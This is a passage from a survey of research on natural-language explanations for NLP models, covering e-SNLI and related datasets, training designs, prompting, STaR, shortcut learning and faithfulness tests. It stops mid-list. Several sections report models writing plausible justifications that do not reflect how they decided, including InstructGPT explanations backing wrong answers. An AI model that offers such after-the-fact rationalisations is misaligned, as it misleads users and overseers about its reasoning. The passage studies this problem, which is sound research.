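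They also recommend collecting several explanations per item. There can be many good reasons for one answer, and if a dataset contains only one, a model that gives another may receive an unfairly low score.

### What people can and cannot explain

Better procedures do not help if people don't know the reasons for their answers. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, draws on psychology to argue that people who can give the right answer can't always explain it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. Similarly, people know they shouldn't slap a stranger, but might struggle to explain why in depth.

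People are also poor at reporting how they reached a judgement. Tan cites work by Nisbett and Wilson on how inaccurate such reports can be, and a study by Norton and colleagues in which people making admissions decisions used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. This objection seems weaker for e-SNLI than for most tasks. A worker who writes that someone holding a stick isn't empty-handed doesn't need to remember how they thought of it, because anyone can check the connection. The objection is much stronger for tasks such as spotting lies, where people may be reacting to something they cannot name.

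People also select what to mention, as Miller found, and sometimes they leave out the reason itself. In one e-SNLI pair that Tan quotes, the premise is that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The explanation, "The men are attending the festival", only repeats the hypothesis. In another pair, the premise is that bikers are on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker explained that the spectators imply a bike competition, which is irrelevant to why the hypothesis follows.

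Some texts that researchers call explanations are really instructions. In one dataset, the "explanation" for deciding that a sentence describes two people as married is that the words "and his wife" appear between their names. A programmer could turn this into a rule, but it doesn't explain why the words indicate a marriage. Tan thinks such instructions can be very useful and objects only to grouping them with explanations.

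Tan is also suspicious of human explanations because people manage to write them for incorrect labels, but accepts that incomplete ones can still help. Like other justifications, though, human explanations give reasons why a label is right, not why a model chose it. In SNLI, the word "sleeping" appears mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premises. If a model answered "contradiction" because of that word and explained this faithfully, its explanation would score badly against the human ones in e-SNLI.

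### Can models write them instead?

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared crowdworkers' explanations with ones written by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers gave GPT-3 the question, the correct answer and 8 to 24 example explanations, and it wrote a new one. Three raters then chose between this and the crowdworker's explanation, for 250 items per dataset. The researchers ran the comparison twice, first with examples from the dataset and then with examples they had carefully written themselves. The table gives the share of choices for each side; the rest were ties.

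| Dataset | GPT-3 vs crowd, with examples from the dataset | GPT-3 vs crowd, with the researchers' examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% vs 20.3% | 78.9% vs 7.2% |
| ECQA | 34.4% vs 52.7% | 45.7% vs 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% vs 63.6% | 40.7% vs 49.6% |

The quality of the examples given to GPT-3 made a large difference. When they came from CoS-E, GPT-3 even reproduced the misspelled "rivers flow trough valleys". Raters often disagreed, and all three accepted GPT-3's explanation for only 46.3% of the commonsense questions and 31.5% of the inference pairs. Its explanations were grammatical and usually factual, but they added less new information than those in ECQA or e-SNLI and supported the label less well. When Wiegreffe and colleagues generated five explanations per item, at least one satisfied all three raters for 79.5% of the questions and 51.2% of the pairs. They concluded that it might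 be better for people to judge explanations than to write them.

Later models write more persuasively, but their explanations are not necessarily better. In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), raters scored explanations by ChatGPT and by human experts of whether rumours were true. ChatGPT scored higher for persuasiveness (4.12 against 3.67) but about the same for soundness (3.67 against 3.63). The comparison covered only ten rumours, so this is weak evidence.

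Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, measured how useful explanations are to a model by adding them to the inputs of small classifiers. On e-SNLI, the classifiers were nearly 10 percentage points less accurate with the best model-written explanations than with human ones, but on a set of health claims they were more accurate with the model-written ones. Some of the human advantage on e-SNLI probably comes from leakage. The models were told not to hint at the label, but the e-SNLI workers weren't, and their wording usually gives it away.

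*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by putting explanations only into the solved examples in a prompt, so the model had to answer each new question without one. On ECQA, accuracy averaged 79.9% with explanations by GPT-4o mini and 77.3% with human ones. On e-SNLI, it averaged 70.1% with GPT-4o mini's explanations and 72.6% with human ones, a gap smaller than the typical variation between runs. Explanations by o3-mini, a model built for reasoning, resulted in only 60.8% accuracy on e-SNLI, so a model that reasons better does not necessarily write more useful explanations.

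## How does a model learn to explain its decisions?

Camburu and colleagues used e-SNLI to train models that give a reason along with a label. They tried two designs, one that chooses the label first and one that writes the explanation first. Most later systems use a version of one or the other.

### Label first

The predict-then-explain design adds an explanation writer to an existing label classifier. The classifier turns the premise into a list of 4,096 numbers, $u$, and the hypothesis into another, $v$. It then joins them with their differences and products,

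$$f = [u,\; v,\; |u - v|,\; u \odot v],$$

and uses $f$ to calculate a probability for each label. The writer also starts from $f$. It receives the label as its first word and produces the explanation one word at a time. During training that first word is always the correct label, but afterwards it is whatever the classifier chose.

Training reduces two kinds of error at once. The label loss, $L_y$, is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The explanation loss, $L_e$, is high when the writer gives a low probability to the words a person wrote. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

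$$L = \alpha L_y + (1 - \alpha) L_e.$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the label and explanation errors each count. Without it, the explanations would dominate training, because their loss adds up errors over a whole sentence, while the label is a single choice. Camburu and colleagues tried nine values and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation data. Learning to explain barely lowered accuracy. The finished model labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same classifier without explanations.

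Nothing in this formula rewards faithfulness, since the writer only has to match what a person wrote.

### Explanation first

In explain-then-predict, one model writes an explanation without being given a label. A second model receives only that explanation and predicts the label. Camburu and colleagues built a plain version and one with attention, which lets the first model use individual words from both input sentences instead of relying on a fixed summary.

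| Design | Labels right | Explanations right | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% | 22.40 |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 49.8% | 24.14 |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 27.58 |

When the model wrote its explanation first, it was about two points less accurate, but its explanations were much better. Camburu and colleagues concluded that when such a model gets a label right, we can have more trust that it did so for the right reasons.

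The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers graded only the first 100 test pairs by hand and counted only those where the model had chosen the right label (80 of them for predict-then-explain), so each percentage is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. The gap between 34.68% and 64.27% is too large to be chance, but the one between 34.68% and 49.8% is borderline. The researchers also selected the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy and the other two for how well they predicted the wording of human explanations, and they used an attention mechanism only with the explain-first design. The order of the two steps is therefore only one possible reason for the gap.

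Counting explanations only when the predicted label is correct also excludes some informative ones. In one pair, the premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a street facing the camera, the hypothesis says they are posing for a picture, and the correct label is entailment. The predict-then-explain model predicted "neutral" and generated the explanation that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing. This is a reasonable argument for the wrong label, and it suggests that the model did not account for the camera. As Camburu later stressed, a "correct" explanation in these experiments is a correct argument for the true label, which is different from a faithful explanation.

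### Reading the label off the explanation

Explain-then-predict, in which a second model predicts the label from the explanation, works only if the explanation reveals the label. In e-SNLI, a model that read only the human explanations recovered the label 96.83% of the time, so the second model hardly needs the original sentences.

Models can predict the labels in e-SNLI from the explanations alone, but this is a peculiarity of the dataset. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) repeated the test with a newer model. From the explanations alone, it recovered 97.67% of the labels in e-SNLI but only 68.63% of the answers in the larger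 version of CoS-E. The CoS-E figure rose to 80.84% when the model could also read the question, since the explanations were written for people who had read it.

The high figure for e-SNLI also calls for caution. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) argues that a model has to work out the label before it can explain it. Explanations for different labels also tend to have different forms, such as "X implies Y" for entailment and "X cannot be Y" for contradiction, so the second model can infer the label from the form without using the reason.

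Suppose the first model settles on "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping", and writes "A person cannot be sleeping while riding a bike". If the second model answers "contradiction" from the word "cannot" alone, the label depends on the explanation's wording but not on the reason it gives. On this view, explain-then-predict may in effect be post-hoc explanation.

### Are explanations harder to fake?

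Models given only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but scored 6.83 out of 100 for their explanations. Camburu and colleagues concluded that using spurious patterns to produce correct explanations is about ten times harder than using them to produce correct labels.

A factor of ten overstates the difference, because random guessing gets a third of the labels right and almost none of the explanations, and these early models explained badly even when they had both sentences. With both, the predict-then-explain model got 80 of the 100 labels and about 28 of the explanations right. With the hypothesis alone, a model got about four fifths as many labels right as that, and a quarter as many explanations. The difference is still clear, but it is closer to threefold.

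A more serious problem is that a model could take the shortcut and still give a correct explanation. The test doesn't rule this out. A good explanation usually has to refer to the premise, so a model without the premise will fail whether or not it tends to take shortcuts. But a model normally has both sentences. Its classifier could choose "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping", and its explanation generator could then use that label and the sentences to write a good reason. The test shows only that correct explanations require more information than correct labels do.

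### One explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar designed NILE so that they could test whether the explanation affects the answer. For each pair of sentences, three models each generate an explanation for a different label: entailment, contradiction or neutral. Each model is trained only on human explanations for its own label. A fourth model, the processor, takes the explanations and the sentence pair as input and scores the explanations. The label with the best score becomes the answer.

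The processor could still rely on only the form of an explanation. If the form shows that an explanation argues for entailment, the processor can ignore the content and predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis from those two sentences alone. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the right explanation had to score higher than explanations of the same kind taken from other pairs.

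They then replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label and measured accuracy again. In one version of NILE without the extra training, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the processor's predictions had depended little on the content of the explanations. With the extra training, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, which is close to random guessing.

This is much better evidence than a high score for correct explanations, because the researchers changed the explanation and saw the decision change. But the test closely resembles the training, in which the processor learned to reject mismatched explanations. The processor might only be checking that an explanation mentions the same things as the sentences. Kumar and Talukdar accept that other shortcuts could remain, and they think NILE's main advantage is that researchers can look for them. NILE labelled about 90.8% of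 test pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the 91.49% labelled correctly by a similar model that chose the label without reading any explanations.

They also rebuilt explain-then-predict with newer language models. The share of correct explanations rose from 64.27% to 92.47%, but the scoring had changed. The original researchers gave partial marks, while five non-experts gave yes-or-no verdicts on the rebuilt model's explanations. The share fell to 76.62% when all five had to judge an explanation correct. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied written and spoken English, 47.22% of the rebuilt model's explanations were correct, compared with about 72% of NILE's.

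### Why counting shared words fails

Human explanations scored 22.51 on BLEU, which measures word overlap. The predict-then-explain model scored almost as high, although far fewer of its explanations were right, and the attention model scored higher, at 27.58. BLEU ranked the three models in the same order as the hand grading, so it may pick up some differences between similar systems, but it doesn't show how good any of them is.

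A single wrong word can ruin an explanation while barely changing its BLEU score. For a sentence pair about firefighters leaving a subway station, a model explained that "three firemen are putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. Graders gave the explanation a zero, though it would have been correct with "coming" in place of the first "putting".

Other automatic scores are only somewhat better. *e-ViL* compared several of them with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. The highest correlation was 0.293, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On one dataset, BLEU had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings.

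Human ratings also have limits. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) compared two models that wrote explanations for ECQA questions. Raters thought 28.5% of the first model's explanations gave valid reasoning, and 10.7% of the second's. But classifiers trained and tested with these explanations were about equally accurate, at 46.0% and 46.8%. Kunz and colleagues suggest that the second model's invented details, which raters marked down, may have added useful context.

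### Explanations as ordinary output

Next, in *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) removed the need for a separate explanation writer and the weight $\alpha$. They started from T5, a language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. They put the word "explain" before the input and trained the model to write the label, then "explanation:", then the reason. Because the label still comes first, this is predict-then-explain within a single network.

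The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3% of e-SNLI test pairs correctly. Raters accepted 90 out of 100 explanations from the model and 78 out of 100 written by humans. The model's explanations had a BLEU score of 33.7, far above the 22.5 for human explanations, which led Narang and colleagues to suspect that it had learned the quirks of the dataset.

If "explain" is left out of the input, the model gives only a label, so researchers can train it on a mix of examples with and without explanations. Narang and colleagues kept all the labels but only 100 explanations. The model still had a higher BLEU score on e-SNLI than any earlier system, but that is weak evidence. They also read the explanations from a model trained on 100 CoS-E examples and found them about as good as those from a model trained on the full set, which is more convincing.

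WT5 could also explain its answers on datasets where its training data had labels but no explanations. On MultiNLI, raters accepted 82% of its explanations. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues had found that only 1.92% of their model's explanations on that dataset were right, even among examples it labeled correctly. WT5's explanations were less reliable when it moved to a different task. After it was trained on explanations from e-SNLI, its answer to one question was that one can obtain a bass fiddle at a music store, and its explanation was that a bass fiddle is an instrument.

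If 100 examples are enough, T5 probably learned most of what it needed to write explanations from the web text it was first trained on, and learned from the examples when to explain and in what format. This made explanations much easier to produce, but no more faithful. Narang and colleagues acknowledged that WT5 might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

### From examples to instructions

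Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, trained models on only 48 examples, for labels as well as explanations. They also tested GPT-3 without further training, by putting 28 to 45 solved examples in its prompt. Raters scored the plausibility of explanations for correctly labelled pairs from 0 to 100. On e-SNLI, GPT-3's explanations scored 42.4 and human explanations 77.4. Among the models they trained, plausibility rose from 16.7 for the smallest to 41.6 for the largest. Entailment was the hardest label to explain, as it had been for the crowdworkers. Neither GPT-3 nor the largest trained model scored above 27.1 on it.

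A prompted model can also explain either before or after it answers, following the order in the prompt's examples. Ye and Durrett (2022) tested both orders on e-SNLI in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was more accurate when it answered first (59.4% against 41.8%). A later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, was more accurate when it explained first (75.6% against 69.4%).

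Ye and Durrett then read the explanations that InstructGPT had written after answering. The explanation supported the answer in 98.8% of cases, but only 62% of the answers were right. The model had learned to write explanations that supported its answer even when the answer was wrong.

Current models can explain their decisions without being trained on a dataset of explanations made for that purpose. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) trace this ability to two sources. The first is the text that models initially learn from, which contains vast numbers of explanations that people wrote for each other. The second is later training on instructions with good responses and on human feedback, which affects when and how models explain.

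One study examined GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions that seemed to call for an explanation. Three raters found explanations in 64.3% of the responses on average, and said they would have given one themselves in 62.5%. GPT-4 explained most of its factual answers and lists, but only 11 of 29 classifications, the kind of task e-SNLI contains. At least two raters agreed that 137 of the responses contained an explanation, and none of these explanations struck more than one rater as misleading. The raters could judge only the content, because they had no way of knowing how GPT-4 had reached its answers. Developers have also trained other models on these responses, and those models probably pick up GPT-4's habits of explaining.

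Showing a model example explanations now seems to make little difference. Dhaini and colleagues gave small classifiers model-written explanations to help them label e-SNLI pairs. GPT-4o's explanations raised accuracy by 19.4 percentage points when it wrote them without seeing examples and by 17.1 when it had seen some, a gap well within the variation between runs. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses e-SNLI to test ten openly available models trained to follow instructions, and obtains their explanations by prompting.

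In *GIER* (2025), however, GPT-4.1 labelled 827 of 1,000 e-SNLI pairs correctly, a lower rate than WT5 had reached five years earlier. Models trained on e-SNLI probably learn its conventions for labelling borderline cases, which a general model has to infer.

Both orders from 2018 are still in use, often together. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) studies both in ChatGPT and treats a chain of thought as an explanation written before the answer. A model that combines the two orders produces a reasoning trace $t$, then an answer $y$, then an explanation $e$ with probability $p(e \mid x, t, y)$. The explanation can draw on the trace or ignore it and justify the answer some other way.

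## Does learning from explanations make models more accurate or robust?

Learning to explain did not change accuracy on e-SNLI itself, so Camburu and colleagues tested whether it helped on other tasks. They took the part of the model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and reused it for ten tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. For each task, they trained only a small classifier on those numbers, so that the results would depend mainly on how much useful information the numbers contained.

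The model trained with explanations did significantly better than a model trained on labels alone on four tasks and significantly worse on one, but the gains were very small. Accuracy on recognising positive and negative opinions rose from 88.46% to 88.78%, while accuracy on telling subjective sentences from objective ones fell from 92.46% to 92.14%. A control model that learned to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of writing an explanation did worse than the labels-only model on six tasks and better on two, so practice at producing text doesn't explain the gains.

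Camburu and colleagues also tested the model on two other inference datasets without further training. Accuracy rose from 53.27% to 53.54% on SICK-E and from 57% to 57.16% on MultiNLI, but both gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. The model's ability to explain carried over to the new datasets much less well than its ability to label. Where the label was right, 30.64% of the explanations were correct on SICK-E and hardly any were correct on MultiNLI.

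Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, reviewed this and later attempts to train models to write explanations, using human-written ones as targets. None had improved performance on the task itself. Hase and Bansal found it surprising, and possibly concerning, that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without this affecting how it did the task. The result suggests that the explanations may not describe how the model makes its decisions.

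### When does an explanation tell a model something new?

A model can also take an explanation as input. Hase and Bansal argue that the explanation can then help only if the model can infer something relevant from the original input and the explanation together that it could not infer as well from the original input alone. They built an artificial task that clearly meets this condition.

Each input is a sequence of 20 whole numbers, and the model must decide whether one number appears more often than another. The difficulty is knowing which two numbers to count, which depends on the first two numbers in the sequence. In one example, the sequence begins with 962 and 1, and the explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). This means that when a sequence begins with 962, the model must compare how often 80 and 40 appear if the second number is 1, and how often 17 and 27 appear if it is 2. The label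 is only yes or no, so a model that learns from labels alone has to discover the rule from many examples.

Hase and Bansal let the model look up explanations of earlier sequences. It never saw the explanation of the sequence it was labelling, which might have given away the answer. The model's prediction is a weighted sum over the explanations it finds,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{e} p(y \mid x, e)\, p(e \mid x),$$

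where $p(e \mid x)$ is high for explanations that seem relevant to the input $x$. With 5,000 training sequences, accuracy was above 98%, compared with less than 65% for a model without explanations. Even 50,000 sequences without explanations produced only 87.11%.

The same method made almost no difference to accuracy on real data. On the full e-SNLI dataset, accuracy went from 91.06% to 91.41%, which is not a statistically significant gain. It also did not improve significantly on two datasets about relations between people and things named in a text. On one of those, doubling the number of labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by about 1.3 points, so there was still room for improvement.

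Hase and Bansal propose six conditions for the method to work, and suspect that real datasets fail at least one. The explanation has to supply information the model lacks. Something in the input must make the right explanation easy to find. When they removed the first number from the sequences, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. An explanation of one example must also be relevant to others, and the model must be able to interpret it. The last two conditions are that the part that searches for explanations must work reasonably well before the part that classifies is trained, and vice versa.

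Hase and Bansal quote the e-SNLI explanation "Not all babies are blonde". A language model has probably already learned this, and the sentence doesn't help with pairs that aren't about babies or hair colour. This is only a guess at the cause, because Hase and Bansal did not establish which condition fails.

The condition about interpretation is easy to overlook. In one version of the artificial task, the explanation was only the two numbers to count. A person would find this instruction clearer, but the model's accuracy was only about 75%. Its input was a list of numbers with two more at the end, and nothing marked those two as an instruction.

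### Information or the answer itself?

Rajani and colleagues had more success with everyday questions. They trained GPT, an early OpenAI language model, on the CoS-E explanations to write an explanation from a question and its three options, without being given the answer. A second model, BERT, then chose an option using the question and the explanation.

| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
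| No explanations | 63.8% |
| Human explanations during training only | 65.5% |
| Generated explanations in training and testing | 72.6% |
| Human explanations in training and testing | 89.8% |

The last figure is inflated because the people who wrote the explanations knew the answer. BERT still scored 84.5% when it saw the explanation and the options but not the question. The 72.6% is more impressive because GPT wrote its explanations without seeing the answer. But on a harder version of the dataset, with five options, generated explanations lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 55.7%. BERT sometimes chose a wrong option even when the explanation named the right one. Generated explanations also slightly lowered accuracy on two other tasks, which involved choosing how a scene or story continues.

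Rajani and colleagues then rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to make them misleading. Accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below BERT's 50% without explanations. Both helpful and misleading explanations clearly influenced the answers.

Sun and colleagues tried to separate real information from leakage by training T5 models with varying numbers of explanations. On questions whose CoS-E explanations add background knowledge without revealing the answer, they report that accuracy rose from 40.68% to 59.89%, a 47% relative improvement, but there were only 59 such questions. The comparison also favors the models trained with explanations, because the baseline had never seen one in training, and its accuracy on the whole dataset fell from 57% to 46% when explanations were added at test time. Training with a few explanations raised accuracy by nearly nine points on questions whose explanations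 were useless, such as "This word is most relevant", so part of the improvement came from the model getting used to the format.

Their experiment with QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about how quantities relate, is more convincing. One question is whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and it comes with the statement that a given volume of a denser substance weighs more. The statement doesn't reveal the answer, because the model still has to work out which box is denser. Accuracy rose from 70.88% without these statements to 81.51% when the model had them in both training and testing.

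But someone has to supply such a statement for every new question. T5 models trained with human explanations did worse than the ordinary model when tested without them. A model trained on the full set of ECQA explanations, with the sentences shuffled, had an accuracy of 38.08% without explanations, against 57% for a model that had never seen any. When another T5 model wrote the explanations, accuracy stayed below 47% in every combination that Sun and colleagues tried.

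### Explained examples in a prompt

Researchers can put a few solved examples in a model's prompt and explain each answer, instead of training the model. Ye and Durrett did this with e-SNLI and two question-answering tasks. One consisted of artificial puzzles, such as using a list of friends and jobs to work out who hangs out with a student. The other required combining facts from two paragraphs while ignoring misleading ones. The table shows accuracy without explanations and with explanations before the answers.

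| Task | InstructGPT | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial puzzles | 54.8% → 58.5% | 72.0% → 86.9% |
| Combining paragraphs | 53.2% → 58.2% | 77.7% → 82.4% |
| e-SNLI | 56.8% → 41.8% | 69.1% → 75.6% |

OPT and GPT-3, which lacked the other models' extra training on instructions, benefited little from explanations and sometimes did worse. Ye and Durrett note that earlier work had reported large gains mostly on tasks that resemble running a program, such as adding numbers, whereas their own tasks require close reading.

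InstructGPT did slightly better on e-SNLI when it answered before explaining than when no explanations were used. Because it answered first, its own explanations could not have affected its answers, so any real benefit must have come from the explanations in the examples.

Even faulty explanations were useful. On the artificial puzzles, when InstructGPT answered before explaining, its answer and the facts in its explanation were either both right or both wrong in 89.6% of cases. Ye and Durrett used rough automatic measures of an explanation's reliability to adjust the model's predictions, which improved accuracy on all three tasks.

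In 2026, Dhaini and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation in prompts. They tested GPT-4o mini, two Llama models (with 8 and 70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B on six benchmarks of 168 to 310 items each. Two were ECQA and e-SNLI, and the other four covered spotting the sarcastic sentence in a pair, evaluating logical expressions, judging what caused an event in a story, and school mathematics. Each prompt contained six solved examples, taken from questions the model had got wrong without help.

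The explanations came from people (for ECQA and e-SNLI only), from the tested model, or from an outside model, either GPT-4o mini or o3-mini. Every explanation supported the correct answer. For comparison, the researchers also ran the models without examples (with and without an instruction to think step by step) and with examples that had no explanations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and five runs.

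| Benchmark | No examples | Step by step, no examples | Examples only | With human explanations | With self-written | With GPT-4o mini's | With o3-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 59.3 | 59.1 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Sarcasm | 56.6 | 75.2 | 58.7 | – | 55.6 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Logic | 51.6 | 80.6 | 67.1 | – | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
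| Causes | 58.7 | 64.8 | 61.9 | – | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| Mathematics | 24.6 | 80.9 | 72.4 | – | 69.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

On e-SNLI, six examples without explanations raised accuracy by 13 points, and adding explanations of any kind brought no noticeable further gain. The models probably learned from the examples how the dataset uses its labels. On ECQA, the best explanations added less than a point. But the outside explanations raised accuracy by more than 20 points on sarcasm and logic tasks.

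Much of that gain may come from writing out the reasoning, rather than from the content of the explanations. The explained examples put the reasoning before the answer, and the tested model probably imitated them. Telling the models to think step by step, without giving any examples, also produced much better results on sarcasm and logic than unexplained examples did. In mathematics, this instruction worked better than every kind of explanation.

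The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-4o mini labelled 85.2% of e-SNLI pairs correctly with o3-mini's explanations, but the larger Llama model labelled only 43.5% correctly, down from 73.5% with unexplained examples.

As a control, Dhaini and colleagues kept the examples and swapped their explanations at random, so that each example came with an explanation of a different one. This lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points for self-written explanations, 5.2 for human ones, 6.4 for o3-mini's and 10.2 for GPT-4o mini's. Explanations from a different dataset lowered it by 7.5 points. These drops are relative to matching explanations, but the results also allow a comparison with no explanations at all. The next table makes it for GPT-4o mini's explanations, with the last column worked out from the reported drops. (The figures differ from those above because the control used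 a different selection of examples.)

| Benchmark | No explanations | Matching explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4% | 77.0% | 64.6% |
| e-SNLI | 73.7% | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| Sarcasm | 61.4% | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Logic | 73.2% | 92.6% | 74.5% |

On logic, pairing examples with explanations of other examples removed nearly all of the gain, so the models depended on explanations that matched the examples. On sarcasm, mismatched explanations worked almost as well as matching ones. They may have shown the models what to look for in general, or just prompted them to reason before answering. On ECQA and e-SNLI, matching explanations helped little or not at all, and mismatched ones made performance much worse.

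Faithfulness made little overall difference to how useful an explanation was. Choosing the self-written explanations that scored highest on either of two faithfulness tests improved average accuracy by only about one point over choosing at random. But the effect varied widely. In mathematics, selecting by one of the tests raised the larger Llama model's accuracy by 37 points and lowered Mistral's by 40.

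All four models are weak by current standards, and Dhaini and colleagues found that smaller models tended to gain more. Hase and Bansal had expected explanations to add less new information as models store more knowledge, but they also expected better models to make more use of the information in an explanation.

### Explanations as teaching material

A large model can also write explanations to train a small one. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), small T5 models learned from explanations that PaLM, a large Google model, wrote for several datasets, including e-SNLI. Another dataset, ANLI, contains inference problems that people wrote to fool models. On ANLI, a T5 model 45 times smaller than PaLM outperformed it after training on half of the available examples, without human labels.

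T5 had trained for the task while PaLM had seen only a few examples in its prompt, which makes T5's win less remarkable. Small models that learned from labels alone are a fairer comparison. They typically needed more data or more parameters to match PaLM, so the explanations did help. This seems to conflict with the 2018 results on e-SNLI, where training models to generate explanations barely helped. Those models may have had less to gain from explanations because they already had over half a million labels to learn from.

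A model can even learn from its own explanations. In *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, a model answers many questions, writing out its reasoning before each answer. The method keeps only the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The model then trains on both sets of reasoning, and the cycle repeats. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the gains were comparable to those from training a model 30 times larger. A later version, V-STaR, also uses the wrong solutions to train a second model that checks answers. The survey reports that this improved accuracy by a further 4% to 17% on common tests of programming and mathematics.

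The filter in STaR checks only the answer, so when a model guesses on a yes-or-no question, even bad reasoning passes half the time. *STaR* acknowledges that such questions produced many poor explanations and that nobody had a good way to filter them out. The starting model must also do better than chance. The method failed with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even on arithmetic.

When a model writes reasoning with a hint, it is justifying an answer it has already been told, much like a crowdworker writing an explanation for e-SNLI. Training on this reasoning can make the model more accurate without making it better at reporting how it decides. *RL-STaR* (2024) notes that a theory of why STaR works is still largely missing. *EpiCaR* (2026) finds that STaR often damages calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A user who relies on the model's confidence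 could therefore be worse off with the more accurate model.

### Do explanations discourage shortcuts?

A model can score well on ordinary test data by using patterns that fail elsewhere, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. Hase and Bansal used an artificial task to test whether explanations would point the model to the real reason instead. One comparison determined the label, but in the training data an irrelevant comparison always agreed with it. Explanations did not lead the model to prefer the relevant comparison. Both comparisons fitted every training example, and the model had no way to learn which one the explanation referred to.

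*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) studied the problem in real datasets. The researchers trained models of 140 to 774 million parameters to explain their answers in natural language inference and everyday question answering. They then tested the models on examples where shortcuts fail, taken from specially written test sets and the hardest parts of the original ones. Learning to explain made some models less reliant on shortcuts when there was little training data, but tended to make them more reliant when there was more. The larger models benefited more, and the content of the explanations also affected the results.

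The researchers concluded that training a model to explain itself can make it less trustworthy. This is a problem for the original hope behind e-SNLI, since the explanations may well lead users to trust such a model more. The models were small, though, and the effect may not hold for current ones.

Explanations can also introduce shortcuts. ECQA explanations begin with the correct option, and Sun and colleagues measured how much a model exploits this. After training with only 5% of the explanations, their model answered 93.94% of questions correctly with the test explanations in their original order, but 76.66% with the sentences shuffled.

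Results from prompting are more encouraging. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a small set of human explanations and had them write more. They tested the models on eight datasets designed to make shortcuts fail. One, HANS, contains hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but don't follow from it, as when "The judge thanked the lawyer" is paired with "The lawyer thanked the judge". The method improved accuracy by more than 6% over the alternatives, which included using the human explanations alone. Techniques for choosing the best examples to put in the prompt work well on ordinary test data, but on these datasets their accuracy was 8% lower than this method's.

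The two sets of results are compatible. Training rewards a model for whatever predicts the labels in its data, including shortcuts, and more data gives it more chances to learn them. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters and may draw out reasoning it can already do. As with sarcasm in the 2026 comparison, some of the improvement could come simply from having the model write out its reasoning.

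## How can one test whether an explanation names the real cause?

Explanations can make a model more accurate without naming the real cause of its decisions, but a customer contesting a loan refusal needs to know what actually caused it. Researchers can't simply look up the cause inside a neural network, so they change the input, or measure what the model's outputs depend on, and check whether the explanation fits what they find.

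### Contradictions

If a model contradicts itself, its explanations may not name the real cause. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, built a program that searches for such contradictions. They ran it on the 2018 e-SNLI model with the best explanations. That model writes an explanation first, then predicts the label from the explanation alone.

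The search keeps the premise and changes the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise was that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair, and the hypothesis was that a guy is outside in the snow. The model answered "entailment" and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." From there, the search works as follows:

1. The program writes statements that contradict the explanation. It deletes "not", or it moves the content into a template that belongs to another label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
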